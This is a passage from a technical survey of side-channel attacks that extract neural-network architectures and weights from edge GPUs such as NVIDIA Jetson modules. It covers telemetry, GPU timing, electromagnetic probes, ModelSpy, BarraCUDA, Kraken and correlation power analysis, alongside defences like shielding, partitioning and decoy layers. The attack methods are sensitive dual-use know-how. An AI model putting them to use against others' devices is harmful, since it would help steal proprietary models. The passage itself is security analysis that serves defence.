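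In the same experiment, Anwar and colleagues also tried using only ordinary system readings, such as clock speeds, temperature and power, and the best classifier reached 61.3%. The readings were averages, minimums and maximums over ten inferences, so they did not capture the changes over time that other attacks rely on.

The profiles didn't transfer well to other set-ups. A classifier trained on one of the two GPUs and tested on the other identified the right architecture at most 75% of the time, even though both GPUs are from the same generation. Switching between PyTorch and TensorFlow lowered accuracy to at most 64%, because the two frameworks use largely different GPU kernels. Profiles from a Jetson running TensorRT would probably differ again, since TensorRT merges layers and selects GPU kernels for the particular chip. The attacker would need to build new profiles on the same module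 and software as the target.

Access to profiling tools is the larger obstacle for an attacker. NVIDIA restricted its tools after researchers misused them, and Anwar and colleagues' attack works only where old software or a lax configuration leaves the tools accessible. Patwari and colleagues say these profilers aren't easily available on Jetson devices. Removing the profiler and allowing only administrators to read the performance counters is a simple remedy for a finished product. The owner loses little, because a camera in service seldom needs profiling, though developers who want to diagnose problems in the field may disagree.

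### Why heat is a slow channel

Temperature is often the easiest reading to obtain but the hardest to interpret. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) combined it with power readings to identify transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They took both readings without administrator rights, first on a laptop GPU and then on an A40, a large data-centre GPU.

On the laptop GPU, a small translation model left a visible pattern in the power trace, even at only seven readings a second. Power rose to about 6 watts while the model processed the whole input sentence. The model then produced the translation one word at a time, with more to process with each word, and power rose in steps to 20 watts. A convolutional network drew a steady 27.5 watts with no recognisable pattern, so the result may not apply to edge cameras, many of which run convolutional networks.

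On the A40, the team recorded power and temperature for 120 seconds while each model ran repeatedly. The classifier identified the correct family 89% of the time on average for eight published language models from four families, and just under 85% for eight image transformers. Once the family was known, a second classifier correctly identified the number of attention heads (parallel units that relate parts of the input to each other) in every test, but it only had to choose between a few known models, which made the task easier.

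Temperature rose faster for larger models. But Chaudhuri and colleagues gave the classifier power and temperature together, so their scores don't show how much each contributed. Temperature probably added little information about rapid changes, because chips heat and cool slowly.

Imagine a chip and its heatsink as a single block with a thermal time constant of 10 seconds. After a sudden increase in power, the block takes 10 seconds to cover about 63% of the way to its new temperature. If the power instead rises and falls in a regular wave, the temperature follows with a smaller swing:

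remaining share of the swing = 1 ÷ √(1 + (2π × time constant ÷ cycle length)²).

One inference might last about 10 milliseconds. The time constant is 1,000 times as long as a cycle of that length, so the block damps the temperature swing by a factor of about 6,000. If a very slow cycle would move the temperature 5 °C above and below its average, a 10-millisecond cycle moves it by less than 0.001 °C, which the sensors of a Jetson Orin, with their margin of 0.5 °C, can't detect. With a 60-second cycle, about 70% of the swing remains, or roughly 3.5 °C either way, which is easy to see.

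A real module has several thermal time constants, because the silicon heats and cools much faster than the heatsink. Still, temperature is mainly useful for detecting slow changes, such as the start of a workload or perhaps a switch to a much heavier network.

Even these slow temperature changes are ambiguous. Chaudhuri and colleagues let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each recording, but the starting temperature of a device in the field depends on the weather and its previous workload. Patwari and colleagues discarded temperature for this reason. If a camera runs the same network all day, its temperature settles at a level that depends on sunlight and airflow as well as average power.

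NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers should disable telemetry in security-sensitive settings, such as partitioned GPUs, and that it was evaluating how much it could safely expose. The researchers suggest giving only administrators access to the sensors and showing other users key figures such as processor and memory use. That may be reasonable in a data centre, but Patwari and colleagues used those same figures to identify networks on a Jetson.

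They also suggest preparing several smaller versions of a model and picking one at random for each inference. The device would have to store them all, and a patient attacker could learn to recognise each version. Anwar and colleagues' success with pruned networks suggests that making a network smaller doesn't stop someone with a profiler from recognising it.

### Timing a shared GPU

A program that shares the GPU can measure another program's activity even if the device hides all its telemetry. The earliest attacks of this kind on NVIDIA hardware used performance counters, which record events such as memory accesses. In 2018 Naghibijouybari and colleagues used them to infer the number of neurons in a small network. Wei and colleagues later read the counters as the GPU switched between programs and recovered details of three networks during training. According to Patwari and colleagues, Wei's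 team had to slow the victim program down to separate the network's layers.

Kim and colleagues needed only their timed empty loop for *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, and no counters. On the desktop GPUs they tested, a program could keep the GPU for about 2.1 milliseconds before another program got its turn. They made the loop last 2.5 milliseconds, so it always needed two turns. The loop ran for 2.1 milliseconds, the victim took its turn, and the loop ran for its remaining 0.4 milliseconds. If the victim used 0.5 milliseconds and switching took 0.2, the measurement was 3.2 milliseconds. Subtracting the loop's 2.5 milliseconds and the switching time gave the length of the victim's turn.

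Kim and colleagues repeated the measurement to obtain a trace of the victim's turns. They collected traces of 20 image networks in training, each trace covering one pass through 4,000 images. A classifier then identified the network from its trace, with an average F1 score of 94.4% across three GPUs. The F1 score combines how often the classifier is right when it names a network with how many of that network's traces it finds. The score barely changed when the victim trained on different images from those the attacker had used for profiling.

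Other programs on the GPU made the attack much less reliable. With one to three of them running on the newest of the three GPUs, the average score fell to 73.7%. The score depended largely on whether the same number of extra programs had been running during the attacker's profiling. When the numbers matched, the average was 85.9%. It was lowest, at 50.2%, when the attacker had profiled with one extra program and the victim ran alongside three.

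The basic mechanism could well carry over to a Jetson, where programs can also take turns on the GPU, but the accuracy probably would not. Training repeats the same steps thousands of times, which gives the attacker a long, regular trace. A single inference may last only a few milliseconds, long enough for one or two measurements. A network as small as the photograph sorter could finish within a single turn, so the attacker would learn its total time but nothing about its layers.

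A camera runs inference on every frame, so the attacker could collect many total inference times and compare them with those of known networks. This might narrow down which network the camera runs, but nobody has shown it on an edge GPU with this method. The loop also takes 2.5 milliseconds of GPU time per measurement. On a small GPU that must process 30 frames a second, this could cause delays that the owner notices.

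### Equal turns and separate partitions

Limiting access to the timing functions would hinder the attack, but Kim and colleagues expect attackers to find other clocks. They therefore propose giving every program turns of exactly the same length on the GPU, whatever it is doing, so that an attacker could learn nothing from the length. They suggest using an NVIDIA add-on for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on servers, but report no test of it as a defence. Equal turns also waste GPU time, and an edge device has little capacity to spare. A job that needs 0.5 milliseconds would hold the GPU for the full 2.1.

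DRIVE OS, the operating system for NVIDIA's vehicle computers, offers three limits on the length of a turn, depending on a program's priority. A defender could switch between them to disrupt the attacker's calculations. But the attacker could measure the new limit the same way, so the defender would have to detect the attack first. This is difficult because the attacker's empty loop causes few of the cache misses and other events that existing detectors monitor.

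Partitioning with Multi-Instance GPU is a more thorough solution, because programs in different partitions don't have to take turns. NVIDIA's specifications list this feature for Jetson Thor modules but not for the older Orin modules. Owners of an Orin can avoid the problem only by keeping untrusted programs off the GPU, for example by restricting them to the CPU.

Partitions still share the chip's power supply and heatsink. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that power and temperature readings can therefore reveal activity across partitions. Their experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the A40 doesn't support Multi-Instance GPU. It does show that running other jobs at the same time isn't enough to hide a model. The classifier still identified the right model family 89% of the time with a large matrix multiplication running alongside.

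## What a probe or antenna can learn about the architecture

Telemetry is too slow to show individual layers, but a probe held over the chip can record them one by one.

### Why layers are visible

In a simple network, each GPU kernel has to finish before the next can use its results. The cores briefly run out of work in between, so the current drops. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used these sharp drops in recordings of desktop GPUs to find where one operation ended and the next began.

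The length of the signal between two drops depends mainly on how much work the GPU kernel has to do, and its height on how many cores are busy and what they are doing. Pooling only compares or averages neighbouring values, so it usually produces a smaller signal.

### Reading a Jetson Nano by eye

Chmielewski and Weissbart tested how much of this an analyst can see on a Jetson Nano in *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU* (2021). Their network resembled the photograph sorter, with two convolutions, pooling and several dense layers, but ran in PyTorch instead of TensorRT. They removed the heatsink and placed a probe above the chip. The board signalled the start of each inference, whereas someone attacking a finished product would have to find it in the trace.

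Each convolution appeared as a large block followed by a smaller one for pooling, and each dense layer as a single peak. When the number of dense layers rose from four to five and then six, the extra peaks were easy to count. The operating system sometimes interrupted the work and shifted the peaks in time, but they remained visible.

The number of neurons, or outputs, in a dense layer was harder to determine. Between 30 and 100 neurons, run time rose roughly in line with the number of neurons, but averaging 50 measurements per size was not enough to reliably detect a difference of one neuron. Because a GPU computes many outputs in parallel, adding a neuron may take no extra time if some cores are free.

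The team also swapped the activation function after the first convolution and timed each version 50 times:

| Activation function | Average time | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 33.5 µs | 33 µs | 34 µs |
| Tanh | 36.0 µs | 34 µs | 37 µs |
| Sigmoid | 43.3 µs | 41 µs | 46 µs |
| Softmax | 124.5 µs | 123 µs | 127 µs |

Chmielewski and Weissbart call the activation function trivial to recover, but the timing ranges for ReLU and tanh meet at 34 microseconds, so a single measurement may not distinguish them. The times also depend on how many values the function processes (4,704 here), so an attacker would first have to work out the layer's size.

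The researchers knew the design of every network they measured. Their comparisons show that these features are visible in a trace, but not that an outsider could reconstruct an unfamiliar network from them. They left the size and number of convolution filters to future work.

### Turning a trace into a list of layers

Maia and colleagues automated the reconstruction, though on desktop GPUs. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of the GPU's power cable and recorded the magnetic signal while the network processed one batch of images. They knew the size of the images but nothing about the network.

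A classifier labelled each moment of the trace with an operation, such as convolution, pooling or ReLU, using what came before and after as context because some sequences are much more common than others. The team's software then merged neighbouring moments with the same label and removed implausible results, such as an activation function that lasted longer than the convolution before it.

Other classifiers then estimated each layer's settings from the length and shape of its signal and of the signal that followed. An activation function that follows a convolution, for example, has to process every value the convolution produces, so the length of its signal is a clue to the size of the convolution's output.

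Finally, the software adjusted the estimates so that the layers fitted together. For an ordinary convolution, the widths must satisfy this equation, rounded down to a whole number:

output width = (input width + 2 × padding − filter width) ÷ stride + 1.

Padding is the border of values added around the image, and stride is how far the filter moves at each step. In the photograph sorter, the first convolution has an input width of 32, a padding of 1, a filter width of 3 and a stride of 1, which gives an output width of 32. The software searched for whole numbers that satisfied relations like this one throughout the network while staying as close as possible to the first estimates.

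These rules sometimes allow more than one answer. A filter width of 5 with a padding of 2 also gives an output width of 32. Run time may not reveal the filter width either, because 16 filters of 5 by 5 need 1,200 multiply-adds at each position and 44 filters of 3 by 3 need 1,188, only 1% fewer. But the 44 filters produce nearly three times as many output values, so the next operation should take longer.

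Weerasena and Mishra describe the same problem on specialised chips in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*. They cite an earlier attack that used memory traffic to narrow the structure of the network AlexNet to 24 possibilities.

The connections between layers are also ambiguous. A trace shows the order of operations but not where each one gets its data. If a network adds the outputs of two earlier layers, the addition may be visible, but the observer has to guess which layers they were. Maia and colleagues therefore exclude networks with intricate branches.

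On a Titan V desktop GPU, their classifier labelled 96.8% of the readings correctly. Convolutions raised this score because they are easy to recognise and made up three-quarters of the readings. The F1 score was about 50% for average pooling and 59% for the sigmoid function, both much rarer. The method recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. The team also reconstructed seven well-known networks. After being trained from scratch, the copies classified images about as well as the originals.

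The method would need changes to work on a Jetson. It used batches of roughly 64 to 96 images to keep the cores busy long enough for a clear signal, but a camera often processes one frame at a time. The team expects that a better sensor would work with smaller batches. A Jetson module also has no separate power cable for its GPU, so a sensor on the supply would also pick up signals from the CPU and memory.

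### Recognising 15 networks on a Jetson Nano

A probe above the chip avoids part of this problem. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used one to recognise complete networks running on a Jetson Nano, which processed one image at a time with TensorRT. The candidates were 15 common image networks: seven EfficientNets, four MobileNets, three DenseNets and NASNetMobile.

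Many of the differences between networks were visible without a classifier. The three DenseNets produced similar patterns but had different run times. NASNetMobile took about as long as one of the EfficientNets, but its signal often fell almost to zero. MobileNetV2 and the small version of MobileNetV3 also had similar run times, so run time alone could not always identify a network.

For the automated test, the team built eight copies of each network with different random weights, using five to train and tune the classifier and three to test it. The classifier identified the network in 99% of 900 test traces, using one trace at a time. The weights hardly changed the overall shape of the signal, so an attacker could train a classifier on copies with random weights and still recognise a trained network.

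The conditions favoured the attacker. The team used the same physical device for preparation and testing, and lowered the GPU's clock to 76 MHz, about a twelfth of its top speed, which made every layer take longer. They did not repeat the test at full speed. The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than these networks usually process. The differences in total run time would probably remain at full speed, but small details might not.

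The paper also describes a way to find layer boundaries inside a known network. An analyst runs the first layer alone on their own device, then the first two, and so on, noting how each added layer changes the trace. Horváth and colleagues demonstrated this on a network with three dense layers. Such a map could help an attacker prepare to recover weights, or help a manufacturer check which parts of a product leak.

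### The accelerator beside the GPU

Some Jetson modules have a second processor for neural networks besides the GPU. NVIDIA published the design of one such processor, NVDLA, and several Jetson Xavier products contain a version of it. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay measured the power use and timing of the smallest version of NVDLA, which they built on an FPGA board. Their results therefore don't apply to GPUs, or directly to a finished Jetson chip.

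In traces from 28 small networks with different settings, convolutions produced evenly spaced peaks, dense layers produced a more continuous signal, and pooling produced a much weaker one. Larger filters took longer, extra padding added peaks, and a larger stride shortened the computation.

The accelerator's fixed structure made the number of filters easier to estimate. This version of NVDLA processes at most eight filters at once, so a layer with 20 filters runs in groups of eight, eight and four. An observer who sees three equal time blocks can infer that the layer has between 17 and 24 filters. More filters running together draw more power, so the observer can narrow the range further from the power drawn during the last block.

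Gupta and colleagues then tested their classifiers on LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits. From 100 traces, the classifiers identified the filter size and the number of filters running in parallel every time. They identified the size of the pooling window correctly 99% of the time, and the type of pooling (average or maximum), which the researchers could not distinguish by eye, 95% of the time.

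These scores are less impressive than they look because each classifier chose from only two or three options and the test covered only LeNet's first convolution and pooling layer. The researchers conclude that their method can recover nearly all architectural settings, but for several, including padding and stride, they show only that the traces differ visibly and do not test the method on an unknown network.

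### ModelSpy at a distance

The ModelSpy attack by Xiao and colleagues works without contact with the device, using radio waves that a GPU's memory clock, voltage regulators and other parts emit whenever they run. When a layer reads or writes memory, the strength of these waves changes, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its signal to carry sound. Different layers use memory differently, so how the received signal rises and falls depends on which layer is running.

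The team tested five desktop cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. They first trained their software on recordings of the GPU's internal memory activity as it ran 2,300 architectures, which are easy to collect automatically with a profiler on one's own computer. They then trained it further on radio recordings of 260 other architectures, and tested it on 260 more that were not used in training.

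ModelSpy's best-known result is 97.6% accuracy on layers, which is the share of moments in the trace that its software labelled correctly with the antenna at the default distance of one metre. Long layers count for more than short ones in this figure, so it isn't the share of layers, or of whole networks, that ModelSpy recovered. Correcting the recovered list of layers took an average of 14 changes per 100 layers, and 20 for ResNet-101. The software also estimated layer settings, such as filter size, with 94.0% accuracy.

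Press accounts give ModelSpy's range as five or six metres, and Popular Science gives both. The researchers estimate the working limit at six metres. In a separate test with the 3060 Ti, 86.7% of the layer labels were correct at five metres, and only 42.3% at seven. The paper's summary gives the 97.6% accuracy figure alongside the six-metre range, which can make it look as if ModelSpy was that accurate at six metres.

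Walls reduced the attack's accuracy only slightly. Accuracy in identifying layers was about 96% through wood, glass and concrete, compared with 97.1% without a wall, and accuracy in identifying layer settings fell from 88.4% to 85.7% through concrete. In a preliminary experiment with a larger antenna, the attack worked from more than 10 metres away.

The experiments used only desktop GPUs, each with its own memory, processing batches of 64 to 784 images. On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU share memory, so CPU traffic could add noise to the signal, and the accuracy may be quite different.

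### Custom networks and merged layers

The classifier that Horváth and colleagues used, like those for telemetry, only recognises networks on its list. Reconstruction identifies a network's parts and puts them together, so the attacker doesn't need to have seen the network before. This makes it the greater threat to a company that designed its own network.

TensorRT's habit of merging layers affects the methods differently:

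| Study | Hardware | Custom network | Merged layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chmielewski and Weissbart | Jetson Nano | Layers probably countable, sizes approximate | A merged ReLU has no separate run time |
| Maia and colleagues | Desktop GPUs | Works with familiar layers and simple connections | Training must include merged layers |
| Horváth and colleagues | Jetson Nano | Fails unless added to the list | Little obstacle, because TensorRT built the test networks |
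| Gupta and colleagues | NVDLA on an FPGA | Plausible for simple networks, but barely tested | Not tested |
| Xiao and colleagues | Desktop GPUs | Works if the types of layers and settings are familiar | Small loss after adding merged types |

A new arrangement of ordinary layers therefore offers limited protection against reconstruction, while unusual layers offer more. For example, ModelSpy has difficulty with filters of even width because its training data contained none, and Maia and colleagues' software assumes that every filter has an odd width. But once attackers know that a manufacturer uses such filters, they can add them to the training data.

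Merging layers removes some of the boundaries between them but creates combinations that an attacker can recognise. ModelSpy can treat a convolution merged with a ReLU as its own type of layer. Xiao and colleagues report that this reduced accuracy only slightly, apart from occasional mistakes about batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. If the manufacturer has already folded that rescaling into the convolution's weights, the attacker can leave it out and still build a network that can do the same calculations.

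Unfamiliar software can be a bigger obstacle. ModelSpy's layer accuracy on TensorFlow was 66.9% when trained only on PyTorch and 95.0% when trained on both. It also averaged only 70.5% when the training and test cards came from different generations. An attacker who trains on the same module and software as the target avoids both problems.

It is less clear how much reconstruction adds when the victim uses a well-known design. Xiao and colleagues altered images to fool five well-known networks. On a ten-class task, images prepared with a mixture of common networks worked 31% of the time on average, compared with 54% for those prepared with ModelSpy's reconstructions. Images prepared with the exact architecture had similar success rates to those prepared with the reconstructions, so recognising these networks would probably have helped the attacker just as much.

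### Shielding and added noise

A metal case can block much of what a distant antenna receives, but its effect depends on frequency. In aluminium, a field weakens to about 37% of its strength within 0.003 millimetres at 1 gigahertz, but takes 0.8 millimetres to weaken as much at 10 kilohertz. One millimetre of aluminium therefore blocks radio waves well but lets through a noticeable part of a low-frequency magnetic signal. Gaps around the lens, cables and ventilation openings may leak more than the metal itself.

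Shielding suits a device that an attacker can approach but not open, such as a computer in a locked roadside cabinet. A manufacturer could hinder an attacker who owns the device by attaching the shield so that removing it causes damage, but this would also make repairs harder.

Extra emissions can hide the signal too. When Xiao and colleagues placed a busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer, layer accuracy fell from 97.1% to 88.4%. At two metres, accuracy was 96.6%. A purpose-built jammer could be stronger, but the GPU's signal covers such a wide range of frequencies that jamming all of it could disrupt nearby Wi-Fi.

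Running other work on the GPU disturbs the signal at its source. In the desktop experiments by Maia and colleagues, layer accuracy fell below 50% when the other work used about 45% to 50% of the GPU. The protected networks used 10% to 45%, so hiding them could take more computing power than running them. On an edge device, the extra work would also use battery power and produce heat.

Masking the values doesn't hide the architecture, because the device still runs the same layers in the same order. Maia and colleagues suggest adding decoy operations, whose results the network never uses. Their classifier still identified these operations correctly but could not distinguish them from the ones the network uses, so it reconstructed the wrong network. Each decoy slows the device. If the decoys never change, an attacker could also train a copy that includes them, and a copy with a few unnecessary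 layers may still be good enough to prepare an attack.

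## Whether the weights can be recovered

Once attackers know the architecture, they know how many weights the network has and in what order the device uses them, but not their values. Researchers have recovered thousands of weights from Jetson modules in the laboratory. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic size from an edge device.

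### How correlation analysis finds a weight

In symbols, the partial sum after j products of a convolution is

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j,

where w_j is the next weight and x_j is the input it multiplies. An attacker who knows s_(j−1) and x_j can try every possible value of w_j and calculate the sum each would produce.

Suppose the register holds 5 (binary 0101) and the weight is 1, 2 or 3. With an input of 3, all three weights flip three bits, while an input of 2 makes them flip one, two and three. Correlation analysis combines many measurements of this kind. The table shows the predicted number of flips for four inputs, next to invented readings from a device:

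| Input | Flips if the weight is 1 | Flips if the weight is 2 | Flips if the weight is 3 | Reading (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10.8 |
| **Correlation with the readings** | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.63 | |

The last row measures how closely each column of predictions rises and falls with the readings:

correlation = covariance of predictions and readings ÷ (standard deviation of predictions × standard deviation of readings).

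A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, so the weight is probably 2. The attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts one flip adds, because correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset.

In a real attack, the other inputs change from trace to trace as well, so the attacker recalculates the old partial sum each time. The correct guess stands out far less because the readings contain much more noise. The attacker also has to know when the register changes. Horvath and colleagues found these moments for *BarraCUDA* on their own device by using a t-test to compare traces with a fixed weight to traces with random weights.

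The attacker recovers the weights of a filter in order, because each guess depends on the previous sum.

### The effect of parallel hardware

On a simple processor, this kind of attack can take very few measurements. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a 32-bit weight exactly from the power draw of a microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz. The attack succeeded in 99% of trials with 171 traces and in every trial with 263. The team had first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board to learn the expected signal for each number of 1 bits. Their method still tests guesses about a product, but it compares new traces with these expected signals instead of calculating a correlation.

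The attack recovered only one weight, the first in the network, which multiplies an input the attacker chooses. Even so, it had difficulty distinguishing the true value, 1.43, from a half, a quarter or a sixteenth of it. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and fraction bits that hold the digits. Halving a weight changes its exponent but not its fraction bits, so the products look very similar.

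A GPU performs hundreds of multiplications at once. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) studied how such parallelism affects weight recovery, using an FPGA on which they could vary the number of multiply-add units. All the units received the same input at the same time, but each used a different 8-bit weight. With one unit, about 20,000 traces of the chip's total power were enough to find the correct weights. With eight or more units, some wrong guesses matched the traces better than any correct one, even after 100,000 traces. In a simulation without noise, the limit for recovering the weights was about 15 units.

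In this design, extra traces may not help an attacker. The neighbouring units' power consumption depends on the same input as the targeted unit's, so it doesn't average out like random noise. If the units processed unrelated inputs, it would average out, and the attacker could compensate by collecting more traces.

Brosch and colleagues conclude that parallel computing can protect weights from attacks that measure total power, though perhaps not from a probe that measures only a few units. Their limit of eight units doesn't transfer directly to a Jetson, where different threads may share weights, inputs or both. *BarraCUDA* shows that weights can be recovered from a Jetson Nano despite its 128 cores, so eight units aren't always enough to hide a weight.

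### What BarraCUDA recovered

Horvath and colleagues attacked versions of EfficientNet-B0, a common image network, on two Jetson modules:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked successfully | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Possible values per weight | 35,330 | 256 |
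| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |

On the Jetson Nano, each instruction performs two multiply-adds in parallel, one in each half of a register. Each half therefore adds the product of only one weight at a time, so the attacker can guess the weights one by one. The team searched only between −5 and 5, where most trained weights lie. They also recovered biases, which leaked more clearly than the weights.

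The Orin Nano's instruction for 8-bit integers multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to the partial sum, so an attacker would have to guess four weights at once, from about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The team avoided this problem in the first layer by using images with a single colour channel, so that only one weight affected each update of the sum. In a separate test on a dense layer, they set three of every four inputs to zero. This attack needed about 300,000 traces per weight on average, and the same traces worked for all 512 neurons because the neurons all receive the same inputs.

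An attacker can't directly set the inputs of a deeper layer, but can wait for traces in which the right inputs happen to be zero. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so zeros are common. If half the inputs were zero, independently of each other, three particular inputs would all be zero in one trace out of eight. The attacker would have to record 2.4 million traces to get 300,000 useful ones. Horvath and colleagues suggested this approach but didn't test it.

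Processing images in larger batches did little to hide the weights. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images at a time instead of one, the number of threads in the first layer rose from 512 to 7,232, and the attack needed about 500,000 traces instead of 300,000. A small GPU can run only a limited number of threads at once, so most of the extra work lengthened the computation without adding much noise.

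The experiments assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and the inputs, had physical access, and had an identical device for profiling. For 8-bit weights, the attacker also chose the inputs. The networks had random weights, whereas a real attacker would try to recover trained ones.

Computation time is also a serious obstacle for larger networks. Once the traces were aligned, recovering a 16-bit weight took about six minutes. At that speed, recovering all 9.7 million weights of VGG-11, an older image network, would take one machine about 110 years or 1,000 machines about 40 days, assuming the deeper layers required no extra traces.

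Besides shielding, shuffling and masking, the team suggests a small change to the GPU code that would start the registers holding the partial sums at the bias instead of the usual zero. An attacker would then have to guess a 16-bit bias and the first 16-bit weight together, which again means about 4.3 billion combinations. The GPU has to add the bias anyway, so the change may slow it down very little. But an attacker who finds the right pair can continue as before, and the method doesn't work for the Orin Nano's 8-bit networks, which store their biases in a different format.

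### Kraken and the Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* targeted a GPU's general-purpose cores, but large networks often run on Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Tensor Cores of an Orin Nano running a small network with 8-bit weights.

They changed the leakage model to suit the hardware. On the Tensor Cores, a warp multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs at the same time, so the new model adds up the flips in all 16 registers:

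predicted signal = flips in register 1 + flips in register 2 + … + flips in register 16.

This turns some of the noise into useful signal. In the FPGA experiment by Brosch and colleagues, the parallel units instead shared one input and used many different weights, so an attacker would have had to guess all the weights at once to predict the total. The protection that parallel hardware offers therefore depends on what its units share.

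The team recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, using an average of about 100,000 traces per weight. They compare this with the millions of traces in *BarraCUDA*, but the closest earlier result, for 8-bit weights on the same type of module, needed an average of 300,000. The improvement is therefore closer to threefold, although the GPU also ran at a higher clock speed (920 MHz instead of 625 MHz).

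The team also combined several moments from the same trace that involved the same weight. With three moments combined, the correct value of one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces. This suggests that better analysis can greatly reduce the number of traces needed. But the attacker still had to choose the inputs and set three out of four to zero, and the team attacked only the first layer.

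*Kraken* also includes an experiment on a desktop GPU, the RTX 4090, running the small language model Llama 3.2 1B, with the antenna a metre away behind glass. The team assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight, and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. They did this for one weight in each of three matrices. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

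This shows that information about weights can be detected a metre away, but Horvath and colleagues don't consider the attack practical yet. The result is also weak evidence about a Jetson. Language models make inputs harder to choose because they convert each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker can't simply set most of those numbers to zero.

### Recovering a whole network in simulation

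Neither Jetson experiment went beyond the first two layers. Qaiss and colleagues studied deeper layers by running their noise-free simulations on trained image networks with 16-bit floating-point weights.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | One step attacked | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
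| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The comparison with AES understates the difficulty of recovering a network's weights. The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the network figures are for producing copies that classify images as accurately as the originals. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of the small network exactly.

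Depth seems to matter more than size, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights. Within VGG-11, the simulated attacker needed 500 traces to approximately recover the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential.

If the increase from 8 to 11 layers continued at the same rate, a network with 21 layers would need about 2 million noise-free traces, though three networks are weak evidence for a general law. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 with 200,000 traces took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, at a rental cost of more than $5,000. Analysing ten times as many traces might therefore cost about $50,000, which a company could afford, so noise is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

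### Too little variation in the deep layers

In a deep layer, an input may take only a few different values across thousands of images, and many of those may be zero, so the choice of images matters. Qaiss and colleagues made more errors in nearly every layer with random pixel patterns than with natural images. A network trained on natural images seems to produce more varied values in its deep layers when given similar images. This helps an attacker who points a camera at ordinary scenes, if the attacker can find out the exact pixel values.

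Random weights are a poor substitute for trained ones when testing an attack. The team tried two common ways of choosing them. With one, the values inside the network grew until they exceeded the largest number a 16-bit float can hold. With the other, the values shrank towards zero. With both, the attack recovered no weights correctly in the deepest layers, although it got much further with the trained network. Success or failure with random weights may therefore be weak evidence of how an attack would perform on a real product.

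Some of the difficulty came from the attack method. A convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image, and earlier attacks used only one fixed position. Qaiss and colleagues instead chose, for each weight, the position where its input took the largest number of different values. Using 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed with a fixed position but produced a fully working copy with the adaptive choice. Similar improvements could lower the other trace counts too.

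### How rounding hides a weight

With 16-bit floats, rounding can hide more than the last digit of a weight. The gap between neighbouring representable numbers is about 0.001 between 1 and 2, and about 0.0078 between 8 and 16.

Suppose a partial sum is 8 and the next input is 0.5. A weight of 0.020 would add 0.010, and a weight of 0.022 would add 0.011. The register would round both sums to 8.0078125, so the signal would be the same. About 1,500 16-bit weights, from roughly 0.0078 to 0.0234, give this result. If the partial sum were 0.25 instead, neighboring values in the register would be only 0.00024 apart, so it would hold about 0.2600 for the first weight and 0.2610 for the second.

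Qaiss and colleagues compared each true weight with one of its nearest neighbours and found that how often the two gave the same result depended on the weight's place in the filter. The results matched for about a quarter of the images for the first weight in a filter, about half for the second, and almost all for the last weights of the longest filters. For those last weights, an attacker has to find the rare images where the results differ.

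The Hamming distance model was less affected by this than the Hamming weight model. For the small network, an attacker needed 5,000 traces with Hamming distance and 20,000 with Hamming weight to make an equally accurate copy.

The attacker may also get the signs of weights wrong. If all the inputs to a filter are positive and every recovered weight has the wrong sign, each partial sum has the right magnitude but the wrong sign. Almost the same number of bits flip, so correlation analysis can hardly detect the mistake. In the simulations, a reversed sign in the last layer sometimes made the copy consistently misclassify one kind of image. The attacker can easily find this mistake with a few labelled images of each kind and correct it by reversing the signs again.

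### Whether small errors spread

Horváth and colleagues added random errors to all the weights of several trained networks to judge how much accumulated mistakes matter. Some networks were extremely sensitive. MobileNet's accuracy stayed above 77.8% only when the correlation between the altered and original weights exceeded 0.9994. Among three versions of ResNet, the deeper ones were more sensitive.

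Qaiss and colleagues found that the errors a simulated attack makes can disappear as the computation continues. When they changed one weight in a filter by the smallest possible amount, rounding made more than 80% of the partial sums match the correct ones again within a few steps. ReLU also removes errors when the correct and wrong values are both negative, since it sets both to zero.

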